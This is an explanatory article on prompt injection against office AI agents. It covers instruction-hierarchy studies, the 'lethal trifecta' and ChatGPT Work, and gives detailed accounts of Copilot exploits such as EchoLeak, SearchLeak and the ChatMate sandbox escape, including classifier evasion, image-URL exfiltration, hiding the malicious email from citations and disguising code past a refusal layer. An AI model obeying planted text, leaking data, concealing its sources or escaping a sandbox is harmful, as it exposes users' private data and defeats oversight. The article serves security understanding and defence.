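# Risks of using AI agents for office work such as reading databases and sending messages

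## How planted text can redirect an office agent

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing and using software tools to carry out a task. Office agents do knowledge work other than coding, such as reading mail, looking up customer records, editing documents and sending messages. Their main security problem arises because much of what they read comes from outside the organisation. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to that employee's agent. If the text contains an instruction, the agent may carry it out, using the employee's access to files and accounts.

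Security researchers call this prompt injection. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he coined the term a few years earlier for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one input to a model. An attacker can do this directly, by typing to the model, or indirectly, by leaving text in a web page, shared document or email for someone else's model to read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form and tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which they could steer with web page text that was invisible to human visitors. They also foresaw attacks on office assistants that read email containing instructions, look up personal data and send mail accordingly. Criminals have since tried something similar with phishing emails aimed at both the reader and the reader's AI assistant, according to Mascellino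 (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*.

### From a request to an action

Consider an invented case. Maria manages supplier contracts, and one morning she asks her office agent for a summary of the day's mail. The language model inside the agent cannot open a mailbox. It takes in text and produces text, and an ordinary program around it does everything else. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a review of 78 papers, break the process into a cycle, which for Maria's request runs roughly like this:

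1. The program hands the model a block of text. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and Maria's request.
2. The model writes out a tool call. A tool is a function the agent can use, and a call consists of the tool's name and the values to run it with, for example a mailbox search and today's date.
3. The program runs the search and collects the result, in this case the text of twelve emails.
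4. The program adds those emails to the text the model has already received, known as the context, and hands the whole of it back.
5. The model writes another tool call or, if the task needs nothing more, Maria's summary.

The model chooses each tool call after processing the results of earlier ones, so anything in a result can affect what the agent does next. This is a large part of the appeal of agents. If a supplier writes that the revised delivery dates are in a shared spreadsheet, the agent can open the spreadsheet without a second request from Maria.

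The agent gets its tools for reaching Maria's mailbox and files through connectors, which link it to outside accounts or data stores such as Gmail, Slack or a company database. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard first released in November 2024, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). Under MCP, the owner of a service runs a server that offers a list of tools, and the agent's program connects to it and passes the list to the model. The standard has spread quickly. In July, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts over 950 MCP servers in the connector directory of its assistant Claude. Both figures come from interested parties, and downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because automated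 systems fetch the same packages repeatedly.

The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. It recommends that a human be able to refuse any call, and that the application show the user what a call contains before sending it, to prevent exfiltration, in which private data reaches someone not entitled to it. But the specification leaves the design of the user's controls to each product, so whether Maria sees a confirmation box before her agent sends an email depends on which agent her employer bought. The July 2026 version makes it easier for a server to pause during a call and ask the user for input. The database company Supabase plans to use this before actions such as running a query that would delete data.

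### One stream of text

Once the agent has fetched Maria's mail, its context holds text from the agent's developer, from Maria and from everyone who wrote to her that morning. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text that language models work with. Conventional programs can keep different kinds of input in separate places, but here the only separation is markers that label text as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and these markers are themselves tokens in the sequence.

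Developers train models to rank these sources in an order usually called an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks the tools. The model should use tool results as information but not follow instructions in them. The hierarchy is a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces it.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a test in which the style of a text outweighed its label inside a model. The researchers put identical passages between different markers, which label text as, for example, the user's words or the model's reasoning. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers ran it on a conversation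 with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% when it carried the correct marker, 83% when they removed every marker, and 85% when they marked the entire conversation as the user's words.

The model inside an office agent may therefore process an email phrased like a user's request as if the user had sent it. Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most. This correlation could have another cause, but they also tested the effect of style directly. When they paraphrased one type of attack text to keep its argument but remove the imitated style, its success rate fell from 61%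 to 10%. Probes require access to a model's internals, so for closed commercial models, researchers can only infer this explanation from behaviour.

A second study suggests that the ranking is unreliable even when nobody is attacking. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 models with public weights on 1,080 small tasks, each containing up to five conflicting instructions. In one task, the instructions came from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note, and each specified a different way of writing field names. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B followed the tool result, which should have ranked below both the operator's policy and the user's request.

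Laddha and colleagues found that the order and packaging of text can decide which instruction an agent follows. When two conflicting lines stood in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. That share dropped by 20 to 61 percentage points when the lines stood in separate messages. When an operator's policy at the very start conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model usually followed the later line. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow a ranking of instructions, followed the policy in most of the conflicts in which they acted. Users would see little sign of these conflicts. Judging by keywords, at most 2.92% of the replies that chose between two instructions flagged or hedged the conflict. The study used harmless conflicts and left out the leading commercial models, so none of its figures is an attack success rate for a product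 on sale.

### What training achieves

The difference between the Qwen and gpt-oss models hints that training matters, and the experience of companies that sell agents supports this. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early models would often follow a plain instruction planted in a Wikipedia article, and newer ones are less vulnerable. Most of the attacks on ChatGPT that OpenAI knows about fail because training leads the agent to refuse, but this excludes any attacks the company hasn't discovered. Attackers have adapted, and the more effective planted texts now read like ordinary business correspondence, with a plausible reason for each request.

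To defend its agent against planted text, OpenAI uses an automated attacker to find texts that work and keeps training new versions of the agent against them, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The site also reports that OpenAI concedes that deterministic guarantees, under which an attack could never succeed, are "challenging".

Ye and colleagues offer a reason why nobody can give this guarantee yet. A model can resist a planted instruction in two ways. It can recognise that the text came from a tool and is therefore only material to work on, however it is worded. Or it can match the text to attacks it met in training, which may fail when the wording is new. They argue that current defences rely mostly on this matching. In one of their tests, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a request to upload a file of passwords and keys. The ordinary version of the request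 worked in 0% to 2% of attempts on all models but one, where it worked in 26%. A version in an unfamiliar style worked in 56% to 70%. The models dated from 2025, and newer ones may well refuse both versions, but they could still follow a request in a style they haven't been trained against.

Even when each attempt is very unlikely to succeed, a large number of attempts can make at least one success likely. An article for lawyers on the legal technology site LLRX gives the arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a defence stops 9,999 attempts in 10,000 (p = 0.0001), the chance of at least one success over 10,000 attempts is about 63%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. Ten thousand copies of a message that the model always refuses would achieve nothing, while an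 attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. The figure illustrates how small risks add up and is not a forecast for any actual office.

Training a model to ignore every instruction that arrives through a tool would prevent it from doing work that people regularly give their agents. If Maria says, "Work through the checklist that finance sent me," the agent has to follow instructions in an email. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks and found that existing benchmarks largely leave them out. A defence can therefore score well on those benchmarks by suppressing the content of tool results, and then fail at realistic work. To help Maria, the model has to decide which instructions in her mailbox she would want it to follow, and an attacker can try to influence that decision.

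### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. If a website inserts whatever a visitor types in its surname box directly into an SQL command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name. The database will then run that fragment and perhaps return the entire customer table. In both kinds of attack, text that should have been treated as data works as a command.

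Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's surname separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats the surname as data, even if it is valid SQL. Nobody has to guess what the visitor intended or keep a list of suspicious phrases.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that a database treats commands and values differently, while in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a likely continuation of all the text so far, so a program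 cannot pass it an email and be sure that the model will treat the email only as data. Developers can train models to favour instructions or mark which parts of the context are data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that can be misdirected by someone with narrower ones. His example is a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system can use its authority by hiding a line of text in a CV that tells the model to approve the application. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only make a language model's confusion rarer and limit the damage it does. Where an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, he thinks a language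 model may be the wrong tool.

"May never" is a judgement about current models, and he does not prove that a future design could not keep the two kinds of input apart. His argument also applies only to the model. The program around it is conventional software that can enforce fixed rules, such as blocking mail to unknown addresses whatever the model has written, and he wants developers to put most of their effort there. Willison still holds that the two attacks share an underlying problem, but he agrees that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection with complete reliability, so the disagreement over the analogy makes little practical difference.

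### How a summary turns into a leak

Suppose one of Maria's twelve emails comes from a stranger who poses as a supplier with a question about an invoice. Further down, the stranger has added a paragraph in white letters on a white background, addressed to any AI assistant that processes the message. In it, the stranger asks for the prices in Maria's current contracts, supposedly as part of a routine audit.

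Maria asks for her summary, and the agent searches the mailbox as before. The search result brings the stranger's email, which is the untrusted source, into the model's context. If the attack works, the model next searches Maria's contract folder, which is the private data. This triggers no alert, because the agent is using Maria's account and Maria is allowed to open the folder. The prices are now in the context too. The model then calls the tool for sending mail, which is the outgoing channel, with the stranger's address as the recipient and the prices in the body. Finally, the agent writes a good summary of the morning's mail. Unless Maria looks through her sent messages, or her agent asks before it sends, she has no reason to suspect anything.

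Every tool did what its maker intended. The attacker's influence lay in the choice of calls and in the values that went into them, which is why a draft on MCP security submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, would require servers to treat all such values as untrusted. (A draft is a proposal and binds nobody.)

Willison calls the combination in Maria's agent the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward that an attacker can use to steal the data. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, but that is hard for an office agent because a single mail connector can supply all three. The inbox contains confidential messages, strangers can write to it, and the same connector may send replies. Removing the send tool may not be enough, because an agent that can load an image from the web or show the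 user a link to click can leak data by including it in the web address. MCP makes this harder by encouraging people to combine tools from different suppliers. A supplier can secure its own connector but can't control what a customer installs alongside it.

David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, Maria's agent would lose access to the contracts and the send tool as soon as it opened the stranger's email. She would still get her summary, but she could not ask the same agent, in the same session, to check the supplier's question against the contract and write back, which is the sort of job people buy an office agent for.

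The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it does not cover everything that planted text can do. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a demonstration inside OpenAI in which a planted email led an agent to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter when the user had wanted an out-of-office reply. The attack sent no secrets outside the company, and it needed only untrusted text and an agent with permission to send mail.

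By June 2025, Willison had listed well over a dozen products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Slack, in which researchers had shown that planted text could be used to steal data. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route the data had taken out.

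## The office work agents are sold to do

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a product much like Maria's invented agent but with access to far more than one mailbox. The launch post, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), describes an agent that gathers information from a company's apps, turns it into spreadsheets, slides and documents, and can work on a project for hours. The agent runs on the technology behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI suggests that new users start with a job they already know well, such as explaining why a month's spending differed from the budget or preparing for a sales meeting. It also advertises longer jobs, in which a single request can have the agent turn customer research into a campaign brief, make marketing material from that brief, and adapt the material for different markets.

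### Accounts, files and permissions

Users connect ChatGPT Work to their accounts through plugins. OpenAI's examples include Gmail, Outlook, Slack, Microsoft Teams, Google Drive, SharePoint and Salesforce, which companies use to keep customer records. A plugin can contain connectors, and it can also contain skill files, which hold instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular type of task. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026), an outsider's reconstruction of the product, reports more than 1,000 available plugins. One of them, for sales staff, has 20 skills that work across 29 apps.

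OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says that the agent's calls inherit the permissions of the connected service. The agent therefore can't open a folder that is closed to the employee, but it may be able to reach anything the employee can open, including forgotten files. OpenAI says the Outlook connector also handles shared and delegated mailboxes, so an employee who manages a director's mail could give the agent access to the director's messages as well as her own.

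The cloud version of ChatGPT Work runs on OpenAI's computers, and people can use it from a browser, a phone or the desktop app. The desktop version runs on the user's own Mac or Windows computer. According to *ChatGPT Work*, a Chico State support page, it can work directly with local files and programs with the user's permission. OpenAI says it can also click, type and move files in the background. On a work laptop, it could therefore access a contract saved to the desktop or a program that has no connector.

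Sources disagree about who can use the desktop version. OpenAI announced it for every plan, including the free one, as did Engadget's report, *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*. But at the end of August, Willison (2026) found in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* that only people paying $20 a month or more could use the desktop version or the web and mobile versions. By November, OpenAI's product page, *ChatGPT Work*, again listed the desktop version for all plans, and the web and mobile versions for paying and institutional customers. If the product page is right, an employee can try the agent on company files before the employer has bought anything.

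### Tasks that start by themselves

ChatGPT Work can start tasks without a new request each time. A user can schedule a task to run once, repeat at a fixed time, or start when some event occurs. OpenAI's examples include checking websites and dashboards each morning and sending a report on what changed, refreshing a meeting agenda each week from new Slack messages, and updating a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email.

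If Maria sets up that last task, anyone who can send her feedback can start her agent. The sender chooses when it starts and supplies the text it will read. Maria may be asleep, and she will see only the updated presentation unless the agent has to stop and ask her something.

Shlok found that some scheduled tasks start a new conversation for each run, using a saved prompt. Others resume an existing conversation with its context intact, which at the time only the desktop app could do. Resuming a conversation is useful for monitoring a long job, but text that an attacker planted might still be in the model's context days later.

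The product also suggests tasks. It found an upcoming call in Shlok's calendar and suggested preparing for it, with a request already written that drew on Calendar and Gmail. Shlok only had to select the suggestion and send it, and was delighted with the resulting briefing. This may create a security problem, because outsiders can write to a calendar and a mailbox, and a suggestion built from their text reaches the model as the user's own request, which the model gives more authority than anything a tool returns. Shlok doesn't describe any such attack.

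### Other agents on the market

Anthropic had released a similar product, Claude Cowork, as a "research preview" in January 2026. It described Cowork as "Claude Code for the rest of your work", referring to its coding agent. Willison (2026) reports that Cowork was at first available only in the Mac app, to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, and that Anthropic had opened it to the $20 plan by 16 January. Anthropic also offers plug-ins for legal, sales, marketing and data analysis work.

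Microsoft's version, Copilot Cowork, can write email and reach files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. In May, Willison described how it could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Researchers showed that even these messages could leak files.

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce agents for customer service and sales. Attackers can easily get planted text to these agents because the agents' job is to deal with what outsiders write. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature turns whatever a visitor enters in a form on a company's website into a record of a possible customer, or lead. A salesperson can then ask the agent about that lead. In 2025, security researchers used this form to plant instructions that made the agent leak other leads' details.

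Customer-service agents may also talk to the attacker directly. In January 2024, the delivery company DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers discovered that it would swear on command, according to an article in The Economist that Willison quotes. The swearing embarrassed DPD but cost it little. An agent that obeyed strangers as readily and could issue refunds or change delivery addresses would cost a company more.

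OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, from April 2026, describes shared agents that prepare reports, respond to messages and keep running in the cloud when nobody is at work. A team builds one agent and uses it together, for instance in Slack. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent in Slack can draw on the surrounding channel as well as on its files, connected apps and, where enabled, its memory. Its access depends partly on how it signs in to those apps.

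### What each task exposes

The advertised jobs overlap a good deal. The table shows what each job could expose if the employer has enabled the relevant connectors and lets the agent make changes.

| Task | Untrusted text the agent reads | Private data it can reach | What it can send or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage mail | Messages and attachments from anyone who has the address | The rest of the mailbox, contacts, shared or delegated mailboxes | Replies, forwarded messages, contact details |
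| Answer customers | Chat messages, emails and web forms | Customer accounts, past cases, internal guidance | Replies to the customer, case records, perhaps refunds or orders |
| Query a database | Fields that outsiders filled in, such as names, comments and support requests | Every table that the connected account can read | Answers to the user, and stored data if the account can write |
| Update records | Web enquiries, emails, notes of calls | Customer histories, sales figures, colleagues' notes | New or altered records, which people and other agents read later |
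| Prepare reports | Web pages, suppliers' files, shared documents, chat messages | Company files, budgets, sales and customer data | Documents, slides, messages to colleagues, web pages |
| Schedule meetings | Invitations and event descriptions from outside | Calendars, contacts, related mail | Invitations and changes that outside guests can see |

Customers typed much of what is in a company's own database, so an agent that queries it may read text from outside the company. A complaint stored last year can contain an instruction, just as a new email can.

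Updating records can hide where text came from. If an agent copies part of a stranger's enquiry into a customer's file, the next person or agent to open the file sees what looks like a colleague's note. If the stranger was an attacker, their text could stay in the file long after the enquiry is forgotten.

Preparing a report seems the safest of these jobs, because someone will read the report before acting on it. It may also require the agent to read the widest range of sources, from the open web to the company's budget. ChatGPT Work can also publish the result through a feature called Sites, which lets it build and host a web page, such as a sales dashboard, and keep the page up to date. Willison found that new pages are private by default, but the user can share them or make them public.

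### Willison's examination of ChatGPT Work

In his August article, Willison was most excited that the cloud version of ChatGPT Work can run code with internet access. Ordinary ChatGPT can also run code, but a filter blocks that code from contacting websites. Anthropic's equivalent lets code contact a short list of addresses, mostly for downloading software. ChatGPT Work users can set an allowlist of addresses the code may contact, but by default the code appeared to be able to contact any address.

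The agent also has a full Chrome browser, which can fill in forms and run code on the pages it opens. When a site asks for a password, the user can take over and type it in without the model seeing it. Shlok found that the browser then stays signed in, and a new task began with the Google login from an earlier one. This is convenient for someone who uses several web services every day, but a task about one supplier's website may start with access to unrelated accounts. The product does keep a record of the sites where the agent may act.

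Files also persist between tasks. By the end of August, Willison had 171 folders in his workspace, each from a separate session. According to Shlok, an agent leaves other tasks' folders alone unless someone explicitly tells it to look there, and then it can find and change their files. An attacker might try to give that instruction through planted text, but neither author reports testing whether this would work.

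Willison concludes that ChatGPT Work combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta, with both its code and its browser offering a way to send data out. He bases this on how the product fits together, reports no successful attack on it, and calls its safety "an open question". He wants OpenAI to explain how it protects these sessions, and expects the answer to be the automatic review that Codex uses. OpenAI had named this check, Auto-review, in its launch post, and said there that its most advanced models examine important actions before they happen.

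Willison also complains that OpenAI explains what the product is for but not what it does. OpenAI advises using Chat for an answer or a short draft and Work for a task with a clear outcome. He found this advice almost useless because he had been doing both in Chat for years. OpenAI doesn't publish the system prompt or the tool descriptions, and he writes that he wouldn't have needed to write the article if it did.

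To get around this, Willison asked ChatGPT Work to build a website listing every tool it had. The site listed 223, including six from his own MCP servers. But the list gave little sign of the Chrome browser he had already been using, so he asked for the skill files as well. There were 44, and one explained how to control the browser. His inventory depends on the agent reporting its own tools correctly, and it may be incomplete, as the first list was.

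Before a company decides whether to connect its mail to an agent, its security staff need to know which tools can send data out and which can bring in text from strangers. They can't learn this from an advertisement for faster budget reports.

### What vendors tell users about the risk

OpenAI warns its customers about prompt injection, though not very prominently. In the launch post, it never uses the term. It tells users that they decide what the agent can access and when it needs approval, and that Auto-review helps prevent the unauthorised sharing of sensitive information. *Elevated Risk labels*, an OpenAI help article, is plainer. It lists existing protections, then cautions that some network features carry risks, especially prompt injection, that "aren't yet fully addressed by the industry's safety and security mitigations". OpenAI also warns that planted text can still make the agent's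 answers wrong in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing traffic.

Much of the remaining responsibility falls on the user. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that, before some actions, the product may show a card describing the app and what the agent proposes to do. Users can choose different permissions for each connected account. For shared workspace agents, actions that change something require human approval by default, but the person who builds the agent can alter this. Doing so is tempting because an agent meant to send a report at six in the morning is much less useful if it waits until nine for approval.

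### How much of this work agents actually do

OpenAI reported at the launch that more than 5 million people used Codex every week and that more than 1 million used it for work outside software development. That suggests roughly one user in five, if both figures cover the same period, which OpenAI doesn't specify. Both figures describe the use of Codex before ChatGPT Work existed. They count someone who uses Codex to tidy a spreadsheet the same as someone who lets it answer customers, so the figures don't show how many people had connected a mailbox or let the agent send anything.

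Three weeks later, ChatGPT Work and Codex together had "reportedly" passed 10 million users, according to Shlok. That total includes programmers, so it doesn't measure how much office work agents were doing.

OpenAI's other evidence comes from its own staff and from customers it chose to quote. It says nearly 100% of its teams use ChatGPT Work and Codex, but a team can count as a user even if most of its members never open either one. Its finance staff reportedly cut the time needed for forecasting and closing the monthly accounts from days to hours. Zapier, which makes software for connecting apps, had the agent review thousands of sales leads a month and says the agent revealed seven figures in potential sales. Both accounts may be accurate, but OpenAI gives no error rates for either, and Zapier's figure is for potential rather than completed sales.

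Willison's published examples of everyday use include an animated map, the boundaries of two local districts in California, and a website about pelicans in London's church art, none of which needed access to his email. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that many people at the company connect ChatGPT to Slack. He said their colleagues "really don't like" it when someone else's ChatGPT messages them for help, even with work they would happily do if that person asked them directly.

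Use of ChatGPT's Work agent could grow quickly if OpenAI merges it with Chat. According to Shlok, Brockman has confirmed that the two will merge by the end of 2026, which would put the agent in front of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, a help article updated after the GPT-6.2 models arrived, still describes them as separate.

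## Stealing company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has a longer security record than ChatGPT Work. It answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. From January 2025, outside researchers told Microsoft about at least four sets of flaws that could let a stranger steal this material. Microsoft fixed them all, but the set published in December 2026, like the first, allowed an attack to start with an email that the victim didn't need to open.

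Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security, found the first set and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The firm named it EchoLeak and published the details on 11 June, after it was fixed. It is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

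### How an unopened email reached the model

When an employee asks Copilot a question, a search system first finds material that seems relevant and adds it to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). According to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage and Office files, the company's internal SharePoint sites, and Teams chats. Anyone who has an employee's email address can add a message to the mailbox Copilot searches, even though only employees can ask it questions.

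An attacker can't know what the employee will ask. Search systems of this kind often cut long texts into pieces and turn each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then retrieve the pieces whose numbers are closest to those of the question, so a short email about one subject would come up only for questions about that subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote one very long email made up of fake guides to everyday office matters, such as new starters, HR questions and leave, with the same instructions in each guide. If Maria's company had used Copilot and she had asked how to book parental leave, Copilot might have fetched the fake guide to leave along with the real policy.

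Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". He reports that it worked for questions on various topics but gives no success rate. His team had also considered a subtler version, in which an attacker spreads randomly altered copies of one instruction across many topics. Using an OpenAI system that turns text into numbers, they found that changing and adding characters at random could cut a passage's similarity to the original to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match. By that measure, the two versions were less alike than the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". The team expected a language model to understand the altered passage anyway. Aim Labs didn't try this on Copilot because it didn't know which search system Microsoft used.

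EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim didn't have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything, but the victim did have to use Copilot for something after the email arrived.

### How the instructions passed Microsoft's defences

The email first had to get past a classifier, a program Microsoft had trained to recognise planted instructions and keep them from the model. Microsoft calls such instructions cross-prompt injection attacks, or XPIA. Aim Labs evaded the classifier by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot, AI or assistants. Ravia blames such failures on a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would probably help, but a classifier can't block every email that contains an instruction, because many such emails are legitimate.

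Once the email was in the context, it directed the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and add it to a web address. The context could include the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's files, and details such as the employee's name. Ravia calls this an "LLM Scope Violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. He wants defences to look for that pattern as well as for suspicious wording. Aim Labs had developed a defence of this kind, so it had a commercial reason to promote the idea. The NCSC, which has no commercial interest in it, describes much the same weakness as a confused deputy.

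The web address could carry the secret out because the server that receives a request can record the full address. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the browser turns into formatted text, links and images. A link would have leaked the secret only if the user clicked it, but browsers request images automatically.

Microsoft had anticipated this and removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed some of the less common ways to write a link in Markdown. The remaining obstacle was the content security policy, a list of the sites from which the Copilot page could load images. Aim Labs' server wasn't among the more than two dozen entries, but nearly all of them were for Microsoft's own services, so the team searched those services for one that would fetch an outside address on request. They found a suitable function in SharePoint, but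 it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams that needed no invitation. When the browser requested the image through Teams, Teams fetched it from the attacker's server and sent the secret along with the request.

To hide the attack, Aim Labs also wrote in the email that its supposed recipient should never refer to it, giving compliance as the reason. Copilot left the email out of the sources it cited.

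In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call this the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. Willison (2025) saw less novelty in it, describing it as an extended variant of earlier attacks. The two views are compatible because, according to Ravia, earlier attacks either required the user to point a chatbot at a malicious source or tightly limited what the attacker could take.

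### What changed after EchoLeak

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia doesn't say which of the holes Microsoft closed. The content security policy was already in place when Aim Labs did its research, and the team had to bypass it to complete the attack, although TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* says Microsoft introduced it afterwards.

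Reddy and Gujral recommended that Microsoft and other developers keep trusted and untrusted text apart in the model's input and restrict access to data based on where text came from. They also recommended better filters and stricter content security policies.

Aim's publications conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability*, a question-and-answer page, attributes the exposure to the default configuration and says an organisation could label its sensitive data or stop Copilot from reading external email. The second measure would have kept out the untrusted text, but it would also have prevented Copilot from summarising messages from customers. Labels have not always worked. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose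 confidential layoff plans to employees* reports that Microsoft acknowledged and fixed a flaw that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential in Sent Items and Drafts, despite policies meant to prevent this.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

A year after EchoLeak, the security firm Varonis published *SearchLeak* (2026), which describes an attack that starts when the victim clicks a link. The attacker could send the link by email, Teams, WhatsApp or any other channel. Unlike in EchoLeak, Copilot didn't have to read the message that carried the link.

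The link led to the search page of Copilot Enterprise, at a genuine Microsoft address. That address can include a search phrase, and the search then starts as soon as the page opens. Copilot also treated the phrase as an instruction, so an attacker could write a request into the link, and Copilot would run it under the account of anyone who clicked.

In Varonis' demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mail, took the title of an email and put it into the address of an image. Email titles often contain security codes for logging in to other services. Varonis writes that an attacker could also have taken the contents of emails, meeting details, and files from SharePoint and OneDrive.

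Microsoft's software guarded against images in Copilot's answers by converting each answer to plain text, which a browser displays without loading anything. But Copilot shows its answers as it writes them, and the software converted an answer only once it was complete. By then, the browser had already requested the image. The victim might have noticed Copilot "thinking" for a moment, or an odd-looking reply, but the browser had sent the data with its request.

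The content security policy should still have blocked the request, since the attacker's server wasn't on the list of permitted sites. But the list included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose search for similar pictures fetches a picture from whatever address it receives. The browser sent the request to Bing, and Bing passed it on to the attacker. Bing had also been on the list that Ravia printed in his account of EchoLeak a year earlier.

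Microsoft labelled SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* attributes the difference to the click, which Microsoft counted as an action by the victim and the database did not. Microsoft's scoring seems more accurate on that point, although people are more likely to click a link to a real Microsoft page than most other links. Security filters were also unlikely to stop the link.

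Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft 365* dates the fix to early June 2026, shortly before Varonis published its findings. Varonis advised companies to check whether any site on their lists of permitted addresses can fetch pages on a user's behalf. It also advised them to make an AI system's output safe as it appears rather than afterwards.

### ChatMate: a way out of the sandbox

Copilot can also run code. If an employee asks it to analyse a spreadsheet, it may write a short Python program and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach. Copilot's sandbox had no internet connection, so even if a planted instruction got code running there, the code should not have been able to send data out.

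Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026), by the researcher Ori Lahav, describes how he escaped the sandbox in which Copilot runs code. In his demonstration, the victim receives a Word document that looks like routine business and uploads it to Copilot for help filling it in. Hidden text in the document leads Copilot to run the attacker's code. Copilot had a safety layer that refused to run code for inspecting the sandbox, but Lahav got the same code through by disguising it as an ordinary task. Occasionally, Copilot examined the disguised code first and declined to run it. The code then used flaws in Microsoft's cloud software to escape to the host machine, which, unlike the sandbox, had internet access.

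At first, Lahav could extract only the files that passed through the sandbox in the session he had attacked. About a week later, he realised that the connection could also carry text the other way, into the victim's Copilot. An attacker could ask Copilot to search the victim's mail, files, calendar or chats. The attacker could then read the answer and decide what to ask next, until the conversation reached its maximum length. Rubrik calls this "Remote Prompt Execution". It would give an attacker a large advantage over the EchoLeak attack, for which Aim Labs had to write its instructions in advance without knowing what the victim's mailbox contained.

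Lahav also checked whether he could reach other customers' data from the host machine, and he could not. His demonstration simulates the internet connection to the attacker because Microsoft had fixed the flaw before he recorded it. He writes that an email could have started the attack instead of a document, which seems plausible given EchoLeak, but he demonstrated only the document version.

Lahav reported the flaws on 10 February 2026. Microsoft fixed the one that gave him full control inside the sandbox on 19 March and the sandbox escape in mid-April. The company registered the escape as CVE-2026-32193, with a severity of 8.8, and paid him $48,000. The news site Forkast says the patch came in Microsoft's June security update, but Lahav's timeline is probably more accurate.

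### ReLeak: three more attacks by email

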